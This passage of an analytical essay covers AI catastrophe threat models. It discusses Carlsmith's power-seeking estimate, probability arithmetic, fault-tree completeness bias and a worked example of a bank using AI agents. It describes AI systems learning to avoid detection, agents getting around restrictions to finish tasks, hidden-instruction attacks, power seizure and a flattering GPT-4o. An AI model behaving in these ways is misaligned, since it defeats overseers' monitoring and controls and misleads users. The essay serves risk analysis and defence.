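Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that the second step leaves out remedies at the source, such as the cuts in CFCs. If nobody builds an AI system powerful enough to defeat humanity, it doesn't matter how one would have done it.

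The critics can answer that this remedy would be far more expensive than replacing the gas in spray cans. According to Reason, the book's proposal would effectively outlaw promising AI research. A government would need a good estimate of the danger to justify that, and would find an estimate hard to defend without describing at least some of the ways the danger could arise.

Precautions can also work against each other. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers are a reason to limit access to the most advanced models, for instance by allowing only governments and trusted organisations to use them. The danger that a few people will use AI to concentrate power is instead a reason to distribute AI widely. An official who knows only that AI is dangerous can't tell which policy would help.

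One compromise is to describe a mechanism without claiming that it is the one that will occur. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a detailed story in which companies train their AI systems to stop cheating and stealing, but the systems mainly learn to avoid detection. The story is concrete so that readers can picture it, but its author thinks the details are very unlikely to match what happens. Testers could still learn from it that a drop in incidents doesn't prove a system is safe.

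Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a warning can be true even if its author can't name the mechanism. The critics are also right that a threat model needs mechanisms, because its readers use them to choose tests and barriers. A general warning alone supports only measures that address the source of the danger or limit the damage, and more burdensome measures require better evidence for the warning.

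### Carlsmith's six steps

How an author describes the path to catastrophe also affects the estimated probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument for the danger into six premises and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. He focused on AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans.

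| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
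| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith regarded 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also found that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

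Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps pushes estimates down. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around one half. With n steps, the answer will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. He also thought that if the first few steps happened, they probably had a common cause, which would make the later ones much more likely than they look now.

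Soares's estimates for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six premises gave 69%. He took the difference as a sign that the number of steps had affected him too.

However, Carlsmith's estimates hardly changed. His three-premise version used 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 4.6%. This is weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith had deliberately kept his two versions consistent. Carlsmith also replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that on New Year's Day someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. The chance of that should be tiny, and it would be wrong to raise it just because the prediction has several parts.

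Soares's other objection was that Carlsmith had listed the steps needed for catastrophe but not those needed for survival. In his illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. He gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he did not present as his own view, making the chance of survival only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, for example by solving an easy problem in less than twenty years.

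Each side is therefore accusing the other of the same mistake. A list of requirements for survival or catastrophe gives too low a probability if some of them aren't required. Soares accepted part of this in his 2022 post, which lists many things that have to go right. He wrote that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, because a society competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others.

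An author can check for this error by writing both lists and comparing the probabilities they imply. If the steps to catastrophe imply a 5% chance of catastrophe and the requirements for survival imply a 22.5% chance of survival, at least one list is wrong, because the two chances should add up to 100%.

### How many paths there really are

Soares also argues that there are many ways to lose. The effect of this on the total depends on how much the paths have in common. Suppose one path to a disaster has five steps, each with a probability of 0.7 if the previous steps have happened. The path as a whole has a probability of

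0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

With ten such paths that are independent of one another, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

But if all ten paths begin with the same three steps, those steps have to happen before any path can continue. The chance is then

0.7³ × (1 − (1 − 0.7²)¹⁰) ≈ 0.34

| Steps that all ten paths share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| First step | 0.66 |
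| First two | 0.48 |
| First three | 0.34 |
| First four | 0.24 |
| All five (really one path) | 0.17 |

With three shared steps, the chance cannot exceed 0.7³, or 0.343, however many paths somebody adds. An eleventh path would make almost no difference. An author who lists ten ways for an AI system to seize power should therefore check how many of them share a step, such as the system first escaping its developers' control.

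The shared steps are also the best place to intervene. Halving the probability of the first of three shared steps lowers the chance of disaster from 0.34 to 0.17. Completely blocking one of the ten paths after the shared steps lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A long list of mechanisms that begin with the same steps is a reason to look for a remedy in those steps, even though the extra mechanisms add little to the total risk.

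Most of Carlsmith's premises are shared steps in this sense. His fourth premise does not specify how an AI system would cause a trillion dollars of damage, so it already covers hacking, weapons and any other means. He told Soares that nearly any story of catastrophe implies damage on this scale and a loss of human power. The objection that his 5% estimate overlooks the number of possible paths is therefore weaker than the objection that he set the individual probabilities too low.

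### People underestimate what is missing from a list

A list of mechanisms usually ends with an entry for everything else, and people tend to give that entry too little probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Their tree was for a car that won't start. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", and estimated how many failures in a hundred each would account for. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed.

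| Cause | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

In the first shortened tree, "all other problems" included the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the full tree, people should have given this category 46.8% of the probability, but they gave it 14.0%. In the second, they should have given it 61.1% but gave it 22.7%. They assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still listed.

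Experience with cars helped only somewhat. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to other problems. Those who saw the first shortened tree gave 21.5%, when they should have given 44.1%.

People might reasonably have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the most important causes. That would excuse someone who knows little about cars, but it is a weaker excuse for a mechanic, who knows that cars have ignition systems. Someone writing a threat model doesn't have this excuse, because they drew the tree themselves and can't treat its apparent completeness as evidence that nothing important is missing.

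The experiment does not supply a correction factor, because the right amount to add depends on what is missing. A safety team could instead look at its own record. If the team has ten past incidents and its threat models had missed the mechanism in two of them, one simple rule gives

Reserve = (misses + 1) / (incidents + 2) = 3/12 = 25%

Adding one to the misses and two to the incidents ensures that a team with a short, clean record still reserves something. The main weakness is that past incidents were small, and a catastrophe may arise in a different way.

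Another method is to have two teams list mechanisms separately and see how much the lists overlap. If one team finds 12 mechanisms, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch. But two teams that have read the same papers will tend to miss the same mechanisms, so the estimate is probably too low. It also doesn't measure how likely each mechanism is.

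### How nuclear engineers handle an incomplete list

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used fault trees to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also noted that engineers can't prove a fault tree is complete and can only try to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk.

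By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. The study's rate implied about 0.7 core melts in that time. At least five cores had melted fully or partly: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The three Fukushima reactors also failed because the same tsunami cut off their power, so they are closer to one independent failure than to three.

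The Commission's later guidance separates the gaps that analysts know about from those they don't. If analysts know they have left out earthquakes, they can add them or show that even a pessimistic estimate would not change the decision. For unknown gaps, regulators require several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth, along with safety margins and continued monitoring. They don't usually add a percentage to the risk. A thick containment building, for example, limits the release of radioactive material whatever made the core melt.

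This avoids an argument about how large the reserve should be, but it doesn't settle how many layers are enough. A stated percentage helps an engineer decide, because they can compare the cost of another layer with the share of the risk it is supposed to cover.

### The EU code and the companies' frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives AI companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, taking into account incidents with similar models.

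The code therefore allows for kinds of harm that are not on its list. Its most useful provision for unexpected mechanisms within a listed risk is open-ended testing, in which testers look for surprising behaviour. Companies also have to write scenarios for each risk, but the code doesn't require them to estimate how much those scenarios leave out.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks that set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The companies revise these frameworks often. The table compares the versions they published in 2025.

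| Company | Dangers with set thresholds | Treatment of other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Investigates further abilities, such as cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Researches further categories, such as models that hide their abilities |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Explores how to deal with models that might reason their way around human control |

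OpenAI came closest to requiring a mechanism. Its 2025 framework allowed full tracking of a danger only if someone could identify a causal path to severe harm and measure the abilities involved. This keeps testers from spending time on vague fears, but a danger with no known path can at best be a subject for research.

Thresholds based on ability can cover more than one mechanism. A test of hacking ability is relevant whether a criminal directs the model or AI agents attack on their own, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. But such a test can't detect harm that requires no dangerous ability. A model can flatter its users, as GPT-4o did, without being good at chemistry or hacking.

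### A threat model for a bank

Suppose an online bank uses 200 AI agents to maintain its software. Its safety team wants a threat model that will still be useful if the team has missed the most important mechanism. The figures below are invented.

The team first names the source and the harm: the bank's AI agents cause somebody to copy or change customers' records without permission, at a cost of at least $1 million, before 31 October 2027. This takes a day or two, mostly spent debating what to exclude. For example, the team excludes harm that starts with a dishonest employee, unless the employee uses an agent. The team estimates a 10% chance of the harm.

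Two groups then each spend about a week listing mechanisms separately. The bank also has to keep the combined list secret, because it would help an attacker. The team's record suggests a reserve of 25% for mechanisms neither group has thought of.

| Mechanism | Share of the danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides instructions in text that an agent reads | 30% | 3.0% |
| An agent gets around a restriction in order to finish a task | 30% | 3.0% |
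| An agent misunderstands a request and changes the wrong records | 15% | 1.5% |
| Unlisted | 25% | 2.5% |

The reserve is easy to write down, but it can make the threat model less useful. If the team reserved 90%, the three named mechanisms would hardly affect any decision, and almost any broad safeguard would look worthwhile.

Next, the engineers mark which safeguards would fail if the harm came about in some other way.

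| Safeguard | Mechanism it is meant for | Against an unlisted mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out hidden instructions | Hidden instructions | Fails |
| Fix known gaps in the restrictions | Agent gets around a restriction | Fails |
| Give each agent only the records its task requires | All three | Probably reduces the harm |
| Keep backups that agents can't reach | Wrong changes | Restores changed records but not the privacy of copied ones |

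The word "probably" in the third row is the team's guess, but the engineers can test it. They cross one mechanism off the list, pretend nobody has thought of it, and ask whether the remaining safeguards would have stopped it. Then they put it back and cross off the next. This takes perhaps two more days. If limiting access to records works against each mechanism they cross off, it is more likely to work against one that is really missing from the list. The test is still too optimistic, because a mechanism nobody thought of is probably stranger than the ones on the list.

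### Measuring the harm directly

The team also needs measurements that can detect the harm however it arises, as the ozone readings at Halley did. The bank could compare every change to a customer's record with the requests made by customers and staff. It could also create fake customers whose records nobody has any reason to open, so any access would be suspicious.

False alarms are the main drawback. If the agents perform 10,000 tasks a day and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, somebody has to investigate ten false alarms a day, which takes five hours at half an hour each. When people are busy, they may start closing alarms without reading them.

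The agents should not be able to change these measurements or learn from them, since they might otherwise learn to avoid detection, like the systems in the Cold Takes story. The bank could keep its logs on a separate computer and never use alarms from the fake customers to train its agents. It would lose some useful training data but have one measurement it could still trust.

Finally, the team dates the forecast, names someone outside the team to decide whether the harm occurred, and files a copy that nobody can edit. If an unlisted mechanism causes the harm, the log score is −log₂ 0.025, or about 5.3 bits. If the team had reserved only 1% for unlisted mechanisms instead of 25%, the score would be about 10 bits. Filing the forecast takes an hour, but few companies do it, probably because the forecast may embarrass the team later.

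### Whether the bank can justify a broad safeguard

Limiting each agent's access to records is the bank's best protection against an unlisted mechanism. Suppose it costs $900,000 a year, mainly because agents often have to stop and ask for records they need. If the harm would cost $20 million, a 10% chance of it is an expected loss of $2 million. The safeguard prevents half of that loss, saving $1 million, so it is worth the $900,000.

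A finance director might object that a quarter of this saving comes from mechanisms nobody can name. Without that quarter, the saving is only $750,000, and the safeguard is no longer worth its price. The filter against hidden instructions is much easier to defend. An engineer can demonstrate it in a meeting, and if it costs $100,000 and stops 60% of hidden-instruction attacks, it saves $360,000.

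The objection is partly right. "Something else might happen" can be used to justify any precaution, and the bank could spend its whole budget on it. But leaving out the unlisted mechanisms amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which is the mistake the mechanics made, only larger. The team can answer the director more precisely by calculating how well the safeguard has to work. If x is the share of the unlisted risk that it stops, the saving in dollars is

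750,000 + 500,000x

This exceeds $900,000 when x is above 30%. The director and the team can then argue about whether limiting access would stop 30% of the harm from unknown mechanisms, and the exercise of crossing off mechanisms can help them decide.

If they can't agree, the bank can begin with the agents that handle the most sensitive records and review the decision after six months. A partial trial would cost less and would show how often agents need records they don't have. It would not show whether the safeguard stops an unlisted mechanism unless one occurs during the trial. The director would still have to decide based on an estimate, as with any insurance against a rare loss.
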